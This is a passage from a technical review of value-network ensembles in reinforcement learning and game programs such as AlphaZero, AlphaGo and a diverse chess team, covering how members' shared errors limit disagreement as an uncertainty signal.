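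The drag on a car is a sum over its surface, much as a search value is an average over many leaves. Tangsali and colleagues first calculated the members' disagreement about drag as if their deviations at different points were independent. When they instead calculated each member's drag and compared the results, the disagreement was 15 to 22 times as large. Each network's deviations were similar across much of the surface, so they did not cancel. Oren and colleagues' worst-case bound for tree search does not assume this independence. Neither drag calculation consistently identified the cars with the largest drag errors, and Tangsali and colleagues point out that no uncertainty score can rank cases by a bias that is the same in all of them.

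### How a bounded output hides disagreement

The pressure on a car's surface has no fixed upper limit, but game values must stay between −1 and +1. AlphaZero-style networks often enforce this by passing an unbounded number through the tanh function, which flattens out near those limits. Two invented sets of three ensemble members show the effect.

| Numbers before tanh | Values after tanh | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
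|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, 0, 0.5 | −0.46, 0, 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 | 0.987, 0.995, 0.998 | 0.41 | 0.005 |

The members differ equally before the tanh, but the disagreement in their values is about 77 times as large in the first set. Near +1, members can disagree substantially only if at least one gives a clearly lower value. Low disagreement among very high values is therefore weak evidence that the position is familiar.

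Measuring disagreement before the tanh might help, because it would preserve differences that the final values hide. The success of the energy score in Xia and Bouganis's experiment also suggests that raw outputs contain information about unfamiliarity that the final probabilities lose. But Xia and Bouganis averaged the energy over the members and did not test its spread.

Disagreement measured before the tanh could also give false alarms, because members might differ widely there even on familiar, easily won positions. When a position is always won in training, its label is +1. The tanh approaches +1 but never reaches it, so the network's raw output can keep growing. Once that output is 3, raising it to 4 reduces the squared error by only about 0.00002, so training hardly determines where each member's output stops.

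Subtracting the standard deviations before the tanh would not remove a shared error either. All five members valued the lost position from the theory section at about 0.9. Before the tanh, their values have a mean of 1.55 and a standard deviation of 0.145. Subtracting two standard deviations and then applying the tanh gives 0.85, almost the same as the 0.864 from the final values. The program would have to subtract about 11 standard deviations, instead of 38, to bring the bound below zero. But the bound for position A, the real win in the first section's table, would already fall below zero after just over six.

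### When to expect disagreement

None of these experiments used positions from a game, but they suggest what to expect from an ensemble of value networks. Disagreement should rise most clearly on positions that are far from the training games but that each member still values as close to a win or a loss, since one member can then predict a win where another predicts a loss. The estate car results show that a large enough change can increase disagreement, and the ImageNet-O results show that disagreement is possible when members make confident errors.

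Disagreement may stay at its ordinary level on positions only slightly outside the training data, as it did on notchbacks, and on unusual positions that are no harder for each member than familiar ones. It may even fall below that level if all members' values move towards 0 or towards the same end of the scale, for example if every member values a ring at +0.98. Switching to wider networks could lower disagreement on both familiar and unfamiliar positions.

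A test on value networks should therefore control for the values themselves, much as Abe and colleagues controlled for average uncertainty. It could compare lost positions that most members judge to be won with real wins of the same mean value. If members disagree more about the lost positions, their disagreement adds information that the mean does not contain. Without this control, the test might only show that members disagree more about close positions than about one-sided ones.

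## Value ensembles in reinforcement learning: targets, resampling and random priors

The classifiers and car models in the previous section learned from labels that did not depend on the networks being trained. In reinforcement learning, a value function often learns from labels that include its own estimates, and from experience gathered by acting on those estimates. Both can cause the members of an ensemble to make similar errors, even if they start from different random weights.

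### Labels that come from a network

Most experiments in this area use a Q-function, which predicts the total future reward for taking action a in state s. The agent does not wait for the end of an episode to learn from a step. If the step gives reward r and leads to state s′, the training label for (s, a) is:

target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the agent would take next, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. This label, called a temporal-difference target, includes any error that Q has at s′, so training copies the error to s and then to the states before it.

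The choice of target affects whether the members of an ensemble make the same errors. Suppose that s leads to s′ without reward, that γ is 1, and that five members have unrelated errors at s′ with a standard deviation of 0.2. With independent targets, each member learns from its own estimate, so the errors at s are also unrelated and the members typically disagree by 0.18. With a shared target, such as the mean of the five estimates, all members learn the same value for s and therefore have the same error there. Their average is as accurate as with independent targets, but their disagreement is zero.

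*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that if training fits an uncertain estimate to an uncertain target by squared error and treats the two as independent, the best-fitting estimate has no uncertainty. The value estimate for a state s would then be certain while the estimate for the next state s′ remained uncertain, even if the two states have the same value. An ensemble avoids this if each member trains on its own target.

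### One pool of games

AlphaZero learns from the results of finished games rather than from temporal-difference targets, but its errors can still affect those results by changing which moves it plays.

Suppose a program's training data contain 1,000 games from lost ring positions, and the attacking copy fails to complete the capture in 95% of them. The value that best fits these results is 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.9, although the true value is −1. Every ensemble member that fits these games well will learn a value near +0.9, whatever its seed, so the members will share an error of about 1.9.

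Training all members on one program's games therefore resembles using a shared target. If each member generated its own games, a member that learned to attack rings would produce correct labels for itself. Separate games allow members to make different errors but do not guarantee different errors, as the separately trained Go programs showed. Giving each of five members as many games as before would also require five times as much self-play.

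### How a shared penalty becomes a bonus

Ghasemipour and colleagues study offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot check whether it has overrated an action by trying it. They use a lower confidence bound to keep the agent cautious, and compare two ways of training the ensemble used to compute that bound. With independent targets, each member learns from its own estimates, and the program subtracts the ensemble's disagreement only after training. With shared cautious targets, every member learns from r + γ · (mean − standard deviation at s′), and the program subtracts the disagreement again after training.

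In the wide-network limit from the theory section, subtracting at every step can raise a member's value for a new input, so it is not necessarily the more cautious choice. The value is a weighted sum of the training labels plus a random remainder. Some of the weights can be negative, and lowering a label with a negative weight raises the value.

An invented example with γ = 0.9 shows the effect. One recorded transition leads to the state–action pair A, and another leads to B. The members have no relevant data about B, so their values there have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For A, each member outputs −0.8 times the label of the transition that leads to B, plus its own remainder with a standard deviation of 0.1.

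- With shared cautious targets, the uncertainty at B lowers that label by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This raises every member's value for A by 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36. Subtracting the disagreement of 0.1 at A still leaves the cautious estimate 0.26 higher than the mean would have been without any caution.
- With independent targets, the members have different labels for that transition, with a standard deviation of 0.45. They pass on a standard deviation of 0.36 to A, which combines with the remainder of 0.1 to give a disagreement of 0.37. The cautious estimate is 0.37 below the mean.

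For a whole data set, let C be the matrix of these weights and δ the random remainders. After many rounds of training, the penalties are:

independent: standard deviation of [(1 + γC + γ²C² + …) δ]

shared: (1 + γC + γ²C² + …) · [standard deviation of δ]

A standard deviation cannot be negative, so independent targets never produce a bonus. The formula for shared targets multiplies standard deviations by a matrix that may have negative entries, so its result can be positive or negative.

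To check that this can happen outside the wide-network limit, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with linear models. Each simulation had 25 transitions between random states, with 30 numbers describing each state and 30 describing each action. They discarded runs in which training could diverge. In 221 runs, the shared penalty became a bonus for at least one state–action pair. One pair was enough for a run to count, so the share of estimates that were too optimistic was not necessarily 22%. The next state was random regardless of the agent's action, so the simulations show that the fault is easy to produce but not how common it is in real tasks.

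In another small test, the shared penalty caused no visible problem. An agent moved steadily to the right along a line towards a reward, and the researchers removed all data from the middle. A good measure of uncertainty should be high to the left of the gap, which the agent still has to cross, and low to the right. An ensemble of 64 networks with independent targets produced this pattern. Shared cautious targets gave a lower bound that looked similar.

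The pattern also depended on how the researchers scaled the weights and learning rates as they made the networks wider. The useful differences in disagreement disappeared in very wide networks under the scaling used in the wide-network theory, but remained under another scaling that lets wide networks keep learning features from the data.

### The ant mazes

The clearest difference between the two kinds of target appeared in antmaze, a set of tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk from one corner of a maze to the opposite one. The recorded data consist of walks along arbitrary paths, and the only reward is at the goal. The agent has to combine pieces of different walks, so values must pass back through many temporal-difference targets. The table compares ensembles that use independent targets to implicit Q-learning (IQL), the strongest earlier method tested.

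| Maze and data | IQL | 4 members, independent targets | 64 members, independent targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

With shared targets, ensembles of 4 and 64 members failed completely, whether the target used the mean minus the standard deviation or the lowest of the members' values. The code for shared and independent targets differed in only two lines. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran two random seeds per setting with shared targets and five with independent targets, but such a large and consistent difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

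It is less clear that the hidden bonus caused the failure. In *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023) also switch to independent targets for these mazes, but they attribute the failure to shared targets being too pessimistic. Subtracting a penalty at each of hundreds of steps could make every route look worthless. Measuring the sign of the penalty along the correct route would help decide between the two explanations.

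On simpler tasks, where simulated robots learn to run or hop, the shared minimum with four members did as well as independent targets, while the shared mean minus standard deviation did worse than a single network. With 64 members, the shared minimum became significantly worse on 7 of 12 data sets, and independent targets were unaffected.

Even with independent targets, the disagreement was smaller than the error. In the runs behind the table, Ghasemipour and colleagues tried only two multiples, subtracting either four or eight standard deviations. They also found that disagreement could be insufficient when all the data came from expert behaviour. In those cases they added a term to the training loss that lowers the values of the agent's own actions relative to recorded ones. They think the ensemble cannot evaluate bad actions if its training data contain none. Self-play games between two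 strong copies cover a similarly narrow range of moves, so members trained on them may have the same difficulty with moves that neither copy would play.

Training 64 separate networks is slow, so Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested three more efficient designs in which members share most of their weights. One of these, the multi-head ensemble, is a single network with a separate final layer for each member. With 64 members it trained at 88% of the speed of a single network, compared with 11% for separate networks. The best of the three designs was competitive on the running and hopping tasks, but on the mazes all three failed for most settings, although they had worked well for classifiers. They probably failed because members that share layers also share features, and so extrapolate to unfamiliar states in similar ways.

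### Resampling and random priors

Disagreement can also guide exploration. Bootstrapped DQN, which Osband, Blundell and others introduced in 2016, trains several Q-networks in parallel. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one at random and follows its preferred actions until the episode ends. All the networks can learn from the experience, and each uses its own targets. "Bootstrapped" refers to resampling. In the 2018 version, each step has a 50% chance of entering each network's training data.

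Resampling cannot add labels that are missing from the data. Osband and colleagues point out that if an agent has never seen a reward, every sample of its experience contains only zero rewards, and all members may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in states that none of them has visited. The members would then agree about these unvisited states, which the agent ought to explore.

The same limit applies when data exist but are misleading, as in the 1,000 ring games. If each member trains on a random half of the games, its average label will vary around +0.9 with a standard deviation of only about 0.014. The shared error of 1.9 is almost 140 times as large.

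Osband and colleagues add a fixed random network, called a prior function, to each ensemble member. A member's output is the sum of this fixed network and a trainable one, and training adjusts the trainable network until the sum fits the labels. Suppose a familiar state has the label 0, and two members' fixed networks output +0.3 and −0.2 there. Their trainable networks learn to output −0.3 and +0.2, so both members output 0. In an unfamiliar state, the fixed networks might output +0.5 and −0.4 while the trainable networks output only −0.1 and +0.1. The members then output +0.4 and −0.3, whereas without the fixed networks both might have output 0.

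For linear models with normally distributed noise, this procedure, with suitable noise added to the labels, draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Deep networks have no such guarantee, so Osband and colleagues tested it on tasks that require persistent exploration. In one task, an agent must choose correctly between left and right N times in a row to earn a reward, and each correct step carries a small penalty. Random choices succeed about once in 2^N episodes, or once in a million for N = 20. Ensembles of 20 resampled networks all learned faster than an agent exploring at random, but only those with fixed random networks solved large versions, up to N = 60. Their learning time grew roughly as N³.

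In a second task, the agent had to swing up a hanging pole and balance it, and only the ensemble with random priors ever earned a positive reward. The priors also greatly changed the results on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rare rewards. The ensemble members shared their convolutional layers in that game, so the result suggests that giving each member a different fixed prior network can restore some of the disagreement that sharing removes.

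All these tasks concern exploration. If a program instead uses disagreement between ensemble members as a warning, random priors should help it flag positions far from the training data. But they are designed to let the members agree wherever there are plenty of labels, even if those labels are false.

The scale of the priors matters too, because the tanh function removes most of the difference that a small prior makes to values near +1 or −1.

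### Five hundred networks, or fifty that differ

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, obtained strong results on the running and hopping tasks with a shared minimum, the same kind of target that failed in the mazes, by simply increasing the number of networks. If the members' values at an input are independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of N values falls further below the mean as N grows. By the approximation they use, the gap is about 0.6 standard deviations for 2 networks, 1.6 for 10, 2.3 for 50 and 3.0 for 500. A gap of 4 standard deviations would take about 19,000 networks, so adding networks is an inefficient way to make the target more cautious.

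Ten to twenty networks were enough on most tasks with the other two simulated robots, but the one-legged hopper needed 200 to 500. An and colleagues trace this to the members' gradients, the directions in which a small change in action raises each member's value fastest. The members nearly agree on recorded actions. When the agent's action differs from a recorded one by a distance k in direction w, each member's value changes by about k times the dot product of w and its gradient, so the members disagree by about k times the spread of those dot products.

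If all the gradients point the same way, the members' values rise and fall together, so the members don't disagree about nearby actions. If two gradients of length 1 point in opposite directions, a step of 0.1 along that line produces a disagreement of 0.1, but a step at right angles to it produces none. In a two-dimensional action space, three gradients of length 1 at 120° to one another produce a disagreement of 0.07 for a step of 0.1 in any direction.

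An and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is proportional to the cosine of the angle between two members' gradients at recorded actions, summed over all pairs of members. With it, hopper needed 50 networks or fewer. The average score across 18 data sets for the three robots was 85.2, compared with 84.5 for the larger ensembles without the penalty, so the main benefit was a smaller ensemble.

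The penalty did not cause all of the reduction, since its best weight was zero for two data sets of random behaviour. On one of these, for hopper, 50 networks without the penalty scored 25.3, compared with 31.3 for 500 networks.

An and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of rewarding disagreement itself, using the same number of networks on recorded expert walking. The table compares their own method with the heaviest weighting of that reward they tested.

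| Training encourages | Disagreement on recorded actions | Disagreement on random actions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | 10.6 | 15.1 | 368 |
| Different gradients | 1.2 | 10.5 | 5,236 |

Rewarding ensemble members for predicting different values produced more disagreement overall, but most of it was on familiar actions, where it was not a useful warning. When members were rewarded for having different gradients instead, their predictions stayed close on the data and separated quickly outside it. Evaluations of value ensembles should consider how much disagreement differs between these two regions, as well as how large it is.

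Whether an attack transfers between networks also depends on the angle between their gradients, so the same penalty might make an attack on one member less likely to work on another. However, An and colleagues applied the penalty to gradients with respect to continuous actions, such as the force in a robot's joint, and a move in Go can't be changed by a small amount.

### Learning from other members' experience

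Letting every member of an ensemble gather some of the experience is one way to vary it, but Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) show in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* that this can weaken the members. They trained Bootstrapped DQN with ten separate networks on 55 Atari games. Each member controlled the agent in a tenth of the episodes and learned from every episode. They used no resampling and note that the original Atari experiments didn't either, so in both cases all members trained on the same data.

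In most games and in three of four robot tasks, individual ensemble members scored lower than a single agent of the same size that had learned from the same amount of data. Letting the members vote on each action, or averaging their actions in the robot tasks, often but not always made up for the loss. In most games where the ensemble beat the single agent, its members were individually worse, so the advantage came from voting rather than better exploration.

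To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the same data, 90% of it generated by one agent and 10% by the other. The agent that generated 10% did much worse. The gap was about as large as the one between a single agent and an ensemble member, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games. An agent seems to need experience of its own choices to learn which of its high value estimates are wrong.

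Using fewer members or letting them share layers improved the individual members, but it also made their votes more alike and reduced the benefit of voting. Training each network to predict the other members' values as a side task worked better. On a simulated humanoid, this cut the gap to a single agent from roughly 3,000 points to 500, and the combined ensemble gave the best results in both kinds of task. Lin and colleagues measured the diversity of votes, not the correlation of value errors, so the side task might still lead members to learn the same misleading features.

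The experiments did not include self-play. The problem may be smaller in self-play if members learn from finished games, because they don't have to estimate the value of their own next action. But the results of other members' games still reflect how those members play. If one member builds rings and never sees what happens to them in its own games, training on games by nine other members that avoid rings will not correct it.

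### The agent as a searcher for errors

In offline reinforcement learning, training resembles an adversarial attack on the agent's own ensemble. It changes the policy to choose the actions with the highest cautious value, so the policy tends to find actions that all members overrate. On one hopper data set, An and colleagues report a score of 0.8 for an agent with two networks and 100.3 for one with 500, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Large ensembles can thus withstand a search that defeats a small one, which is better evidence of robustness than a test on randomly chosen inputs.

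An opponent in a game has more freedom than the agent. The agent searches only over its own actions, starting from recorded states, and its policy changes while the value networks are still learning. An opponent can study a finished ensemble and lead it into states that no recorded game contains. Researchers scored the agents in these experiments in ordinary simulators, where no adversary was trying to make them fail.

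Wen and colleagues use what they call adversarial samples, which are slightly altered copies of recorded states, to prepare the agent for new experience. Training pushes each network to give the altered state nearly the same value as the original. This is sensible for a robot whose position shifts by a millimetre. But in Go, one added stone can decide whether a ring of stones lives or dies, so the same training could teach every network in the ensemble to ignore that difference.

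## Teams of networks in chess and other games

In the experiments on robots and video games, the members of an ensemble evaluated individual actions. Board-game programs also search, so their designers must decide at what stage to combine the members. There are three common choices:

- The program grows a single search tree, and all members evaluate every leaf. The average of their values goes into the tree.
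- Each member runs its own search, and the program plays the move that most of them prefer.
- Each member runs its own search, and a rule then selects one member, whose move the program plays.

An invented position with two possible moves shows how the results can differ.

| | Value of move A | Value of move B | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | +0.9 | +0.2 | A |
| Member 2 | −0.5 | +0.1 | B |
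| Member 3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | B |
| Mean | +0.10 | +0.13 | B |

Averaging and voting both lead to B, while selecting the member with the highest value leads to A. Selection therefore does better if A is a win that only member 1 has found, and worse if A is a trap that only member 1 has missed. Averaging at the leaves also affects which moves the program examines, because low values from members 2 and 3 would steer the search away from A before it could find the win. If all three members overrate A, the program plays it under every method.

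### AlphaGo's two evaluators

AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, averaged two very different evaluations at each leaf, one from a value network and one from a rollout. In a rollout, the program quickly plays out the rest of the game and scores the final board by the rules. The combination won more than 95% of games against versions that used only the network or only rollouts, according to the summary of the original results in *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2019).

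The two evaluators err for different reasons. The network can misjudge a shape that was rare in its training games. A rollout does not rely on that learned judgement, but its quick moves are often bad. Some of the resulting errors vary from one rollout to the next, so they average out over a large tree. If both evaluators had errors of the same size, averaging them would reduce the typical error by 29% if the errors were uncorrelated and by 11% if their correlation were 0.6. The match result is consistent with a low correlation but does not establish one, because playing strength is weak evidence about the accuracy of values.

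Rollouts might not have protected AlphaGo from the cyclic attack on Go programs. If the network valued a lost ring position at +0.98 and the ring was captured in half of the rollouts, the rollouts would average 0. Averaging the two evaluations would then give +0.49, which still has the wrong sign. But the 0.98 gap between them would be a much clearer warning than several similar networks would probably give.

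### A small and a large network in NoGo

Lan and colleagues combined two networks of different sizes in NoGo, a game played on a 9 by 9 Go board in which captures are illegal and a player who cannot move loses. The large network has twice as many filters per layer and twice as many blocks of layers as the small one, so each evaluation takes about eight times as much computation. Each network has its own search tree. The small network's search explores widely, and the large network evaluates the positions that this search has visited most. When a position is in both trees, both searches use the average of the two networks' values.

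Both networks learned from the same 200,000 games, played by an older program called HaHaNoGo. Lan and colleagues gave every version the same amount of computing per move and measured its Elo rating in 1,000 games against HaHaNoGo. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of 64%. The largest budget was enough for 1,600 evaluations by the large network. The combination split this budget equally between the two networks, which allowed 800 large evaluations and 6,400 small ones. It reached 527 Elo, compared with at most 472 for the large network alone and 323 for the small one.

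Near the top of the scale, that rating gap corresponds to a small difference in win rate. A rating of 527 means winning 95.4% of games against HaHaNoGo, and 472 means winning about 93.8%. With 1,000 games each, this difference could occur by chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the combination also beat both networks at smaller budgets and did better than four single networks of intermediate size. For each of eight pairs of networks that had learned by self-play, the combination was also stronger than either member.

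The study does not show how much of the gain came from averaging networks that make different errors. The combination also directs the evaluations that take more computation to the positions where they seem most useful, which could help even if the two networks made the same mistakes. Testing a pair of equally large networks with different seeds would have helped separate the two effects. The comparison does hold the amount of computation constant, unlike many ensemble experiments.

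### Training ten chess players in one network

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah et al., 2023) describes a DeepMind chess team that selects among its players. The team is a version of AlphaZero in which a single network, with one set of shared weights, represents up to ten players. The network takes the board and a player label as input, and changing the label changes the policy and the values. Together the players play as many training games as an ordinary AlphaZero, so each plays only a fraction of the usual number.

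To make the players differ, training rewards them for reaching unusual arrangements of pieces. Let φ record which pieces stand on which squares after a move, along with the remaining rights to castle (a special move that brings the king to safety). Let ψᵢ be the average of φ over player i's games, and let j be the player whose average is closest to it. The reward is:

(1 − (d/ℓ)³) · φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

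Here d is the distance between the two averages and ℓ is the distance the designers want. If player i often puts a bishop on a square where player j rarely does, i earns extra reward for having it there. At half the desired distance, the factor in front is 0.875. It falls to zero at the desired distance and becomes negative beyond it, which pulls the players back together. The designers meant this limit to stop the players from playing badly just to be different.

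Player 0 receives no extra reward and learns only from the results of its games. The other players maximise a mixture of the result and the extra reward, and their searches use the same mixture. Because they are rewarded for different positions, their values can differ even when they expect the same result. The spread of these values would therefore be a poor measure of disagreement about who is winning.

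The players developed different styles. Some castled earlier than others, and one often developed a bishop to the long diagonal. Across 3,233 standard openings, the team chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position with 400 simulations, the number used in training. With 100,000 simulations, the average fell to 1.65. Longer searches made the players' choices more alike, but this does not show whether they converged on the right moves or on common mistakes.

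### Why the puzzles are hard

Zahavy and colleagues tested the team on puzzles that chess programs find difficult. Puzzles in the Challenge set require a sequence of correct moves. The Penrose set is named after the physicist Roger Penrose, who composed two of its positions. Many positions in the set are fortresses, which are draws because the side with far more material cannot break through. A program passes a Penrose position if its value after search is within 0.25 of the correct result on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to within 0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1. The Penrose scores therefore test values directly, unlike the scores for choosing moves.

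After a shortened training run, AlphaZero solved 11.76% of the Challenge set and 3.64% of the Penrose set with a million simulations per position. In Penrose's original position, its network predicted a win for White. Search changed the prediction to a loss, but the correct result is a draw.

To find out whether lack of experience was the cause, Zahavy and colleagues started half of the training games from puzzle positions, without giving the program the solutions. It then solved 76.47% of the Challenge set and 96.23% of the Penrose set. The network could therefore learn to evaluate these positions from its own games.

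The researchers ran two further tests to see whether this knowledge carried over to new positions. In the first, they held back a random part of the Penrose set from training, and the program solved 88.24% of those positions. But many of them were variations of training positions. In the second, the researchers held back Penrose's original position and all its variations, and trained the program on the rest of the set, including the other Penrose position. It solved only 11.76% of the positions they had held back. The program had learned to handle particular fortresses but not to recognise fortresses in general. The Go programs that learned to resist one version of the cyclic attack but lost to the next had a similar limitation.

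### What the team solved

With full training and 100 million simulations per position, ordinary AlphaZero was much stronger, so its scores cannot be compared with those from the shortened run. The table gives the percentage solved in this larger experiment. Hard Talkchess and Lichess are collections of puzzles that chess engines found difficult. STS tests strategic understanding and gives partial credit. The last column, calculated from the team's scores, shows how often every other player also failed when player 0 failed.

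| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Player chosen by the rule | At least one player | All others fail when player 0 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 | 81% |
| Penrose | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 91% |
| Hard Talkchess | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 50% |
| Lichess | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 35% |
| STS | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 99.4 | – |

On Hard Talkchess, the other players on the team between them solved half of the puzzles that player 0 failed. But on the Penrose positions, when player 0's value was wrong, the values of all nine other players were also wrong in 91% of cases. If each of the nine had failed independently on half the positions, they would all have failed together about 0.2% of the time. Their failures may coincide because the players share one network or because they had no training on these positions.

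Stockfish 15, a leading chess engine that uses a different search method, solved 56.6% of the Penrose set when given 20 minutes per move, only slightly more than all ten players combined. Zahavy and colleagues do not report whether Stockfish failed on the same positions as the team.

These results are averages over three searches, from one training run each for AlphaZero and the team. The Challenge and Penrose sets are small, so solving a few more or fewer puzzles changes the percentages noticeably. With only a million simulations, the fully trained AlphaZero solved 28.9% of the Challenge set and the team's chosen player solved 17.8%, which reverses the order in the table.

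The team also uses more computing during play, because each of its ten players runs a full search. On Lichess, this cannot explain the whole advantage, because the team scored 94.3% with ten searches of a million simulations each, while AlphaZero scored 93.7% with a single search of 100 million. AlphaZero's single long search scored higher than the team's ten shorter ones on the other four sets, so it remains unclear which would score higher with equal computing.

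In another comparison, using the shortened training and the Lichess puzzles, player 0 searched several times with different random choices. A team of different players solved more puzzles than player 0 did in the same number of attempts, at every team size and search length tested, so the differences between players helped beyond the benefit of repeated attempts.

### Seeds compared with deliberate variety

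Zahavy and colleagues also treated three ordinary AlphaZeros, trained with different random seeds, as a team. Each seed produced its own self-play games. The team solved more puzzles than a single AlphaZero on all five puzzle sets, both when a rule chose which player would answer and when a puzzle counted as solved if any player solved it. Separate training runs gave the team some useful variety, even without a reward for being different.

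Three runs of the chess team, with all their players combined, solved considerably more puzzles than the three AlphaZeros. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that both the seeds and the reward contributed. But each run had five players, so the comparison was between fifteen candidates and three. A larger group is more likely to include someone who solves a puzzle, even if its members are no more varied. The two groups took equal amounts of training, so the labelled network produces more players for the same amount of training. The result does not show that two of its players differ more than two separately trained networks do. Comparing three players from one labelled network with three separately trained networks would test this.

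### Choosing the right player

The score for "at least one player" assumes that someone already knows the solution. In a real game, the program has to pick a player from the search results alone. Zahavy and colleagues tested four rules:

- Pick the player whose search visited one move most often.
- Pick the player with the highest value.
- Pick the player with the highest value after subtracting the exploration bonus U from each move's value Q.
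- Find all players whose values are within a small gap of the highest, then pick the one with the lowest value among them.

The rule with Q − U is called a lower confidence bound, but U comes from a single player's search and does not measure disagreement among the players. A player can search a misjudged position thoroughly and still have a high value and a small U.

They mainly used the gap rule, which is meant to reduce overestimation but has a limited effect because the gap is usually small. Suppose three players value a drawn fortress at +0.80, +0.77 and +0.10, and the gap is 0.05. The highest-value rule picks the player at +0.80, and the gap rule picks the one at +0.77. Neither picks the player at +0.10, whose estimate is nearly right.

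Preferring high values makes sense when a puzzle contains a hidden win, since a player that has found the win will usually assign a high value. This may be why the rule improved on player 0 by 9.2 percentage points on Hard Talkchess but slightly reduced the score on the Penrose set, where the difficulty is often seeing that an apparent win is a draw. The rule achieved 58% of the possible improvement over player 0 on Hard Talkchess and none of it on the Challenge set.

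After the shortened training, selection improved on player 0 by 11.1 points on Hard Talkchess, 7.3 on Lichess, 2.9 on Penrose, 2.2 on Challenge and 0.9 on STS. Choosing a player before the search, for example by its raw value, did no better than always using player 0. Switching between players within one search also performed poorly. These experiments do not show how the team would have done by averaging all the players' values or voting on moves.

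### A gain of 50 Elo

Every player on the team slightly outscored AlphaZero in matches. The games began from 74 openings that gave one side an advantage, and both programs used 400 simulations per move. Player 0 was the strongest, scoring 54.25%, or about 30 Elo above AlphaZero. With a player selected for each opening, the team scored 57.18%, a lead of 50 Elo.

For each opening and colour, the researchers chose a player based on the players' results in other games against the same AlphaZero, not through the search. They used 500 random seeds in all and left out the game being scored, so its result did not affect the choice. The gain of 50 Elo shows that different players are better in different openings and that this can be learned from many games against one fixed opponent, but it does not show that a program can recognise which player has the right value in an unfamiliar position.

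### Estimating errors without true values

Nobody knows the true values of most Go positions, even on a 9 by 9 board, so *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) measured value errors indirectly. Its network predicts a value for the position and a separate value for each move. The researchers compared these predictions with the network's own values for the positions one move later, using 8,192 positions from game openings.

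The gaps varied more for the values of individual moves than for the values of whole positions, and most of all for moves that the search seldom examines. Once rescaled for each position, the gaps were roughly normally distributed, but with more extreme values. This makes the measure useful for finding inconsistent estimates, but it cannot reveal a consistent mistake. If the network gives the side to move +0.98 in a lost ring position and still gives that side +0.98 after its next move, the gap is zero and the error is 1.98. An ensemble of networks that all made this mistake would also pass the test.

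Oren and colleagues used visit counts to estimate how uncertain each move's value was, and adjusted the policy less where the uncertainty was higher. In 9 by 9 Go, this raised the program's rating by 108 Elo on average over five training runs, and by 277 Elo when the network also predicted a value for each move. The program used a single network, so treating uncertain values cautiously can help even without an ensemble.

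In a set of small mazes, they added independent random errors of known size to exact values. Their method worked better than the alternatives, and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation brought no benefit. A lower confidence bound is therefore not necessarily the best way to use an uncertainty estimate, even a correct one. However, the added errors were centred on zero, unlike the errors of networks that all misjudge a fortress or a ring in the same way.

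For robot tasks, the same work uses pairs of value networks and measures their disagreement in a way that would also suit games. It subtracts each network's average value for the state from its value for an action, then compares the results. Suppose one network values moves A and B at +0.7 and +0.6, and another values them at +0.3 and +0.2. The values differ by 0.4, but both networks value A 0.1 higher than B, so the disagreement does not affect the choice between them. A program that is estimating whether a position is winning still needs the disagreement about the values themselves.

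### Fixed puzzles and adaptive opponents

Hard puzzles are a stricter test than ordinary games because they are off-distribution, and people selected many of them because they fool chess engines. But nobody chose them by searching for errors that all ten players share. Neither the puzzle experiment nor the matches are an adaptive attack, because the puzzle positions are fixed and the AlphaZero in the matches did not train to beat the team.

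A selection rule that follows the highest value lets one player contribute a brilliant move, but it also lets one player's error lose the game, and an opponent could exploit this. Suppose that each of five players overrates 4% of lost positions, with independent errors. The rule would then follow an overrating player on about 18% of lost positions, whereas in an average the other four values would often correct the mistake. An opponent would only need to reach positions that one player greatly overrates, even if the others do not share the error.

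A direct test would be to freeze the team and train an opponent against it that can see every player's values and the selection rule. Repeating the test on a team that averages its values would show whether selection, which solves more puzzles, also leads to more exploitable mistakes.

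## Which differences between members make their errors less alike

Three AlphaZeros that differed only in their random seeds solved more chess puzzles as a team than one did alone, although their training did not reward them for differing. Designers can also vary the training settings, the architecture, the data or what each network learns to predict. The broadest comparison of these options comes from image classification, so its percentages do not apply to games, but its ranking suggests which to try first.

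### Networks of similar accuracy

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied 82 image classifiers. They paired a base network, a ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, with each of the others, and grouped the pairs by how the second network's training differed from the base network's. For each pair, they measured the share of test images on which exactly one of the two was right, since those are the images where one member could correct the other.

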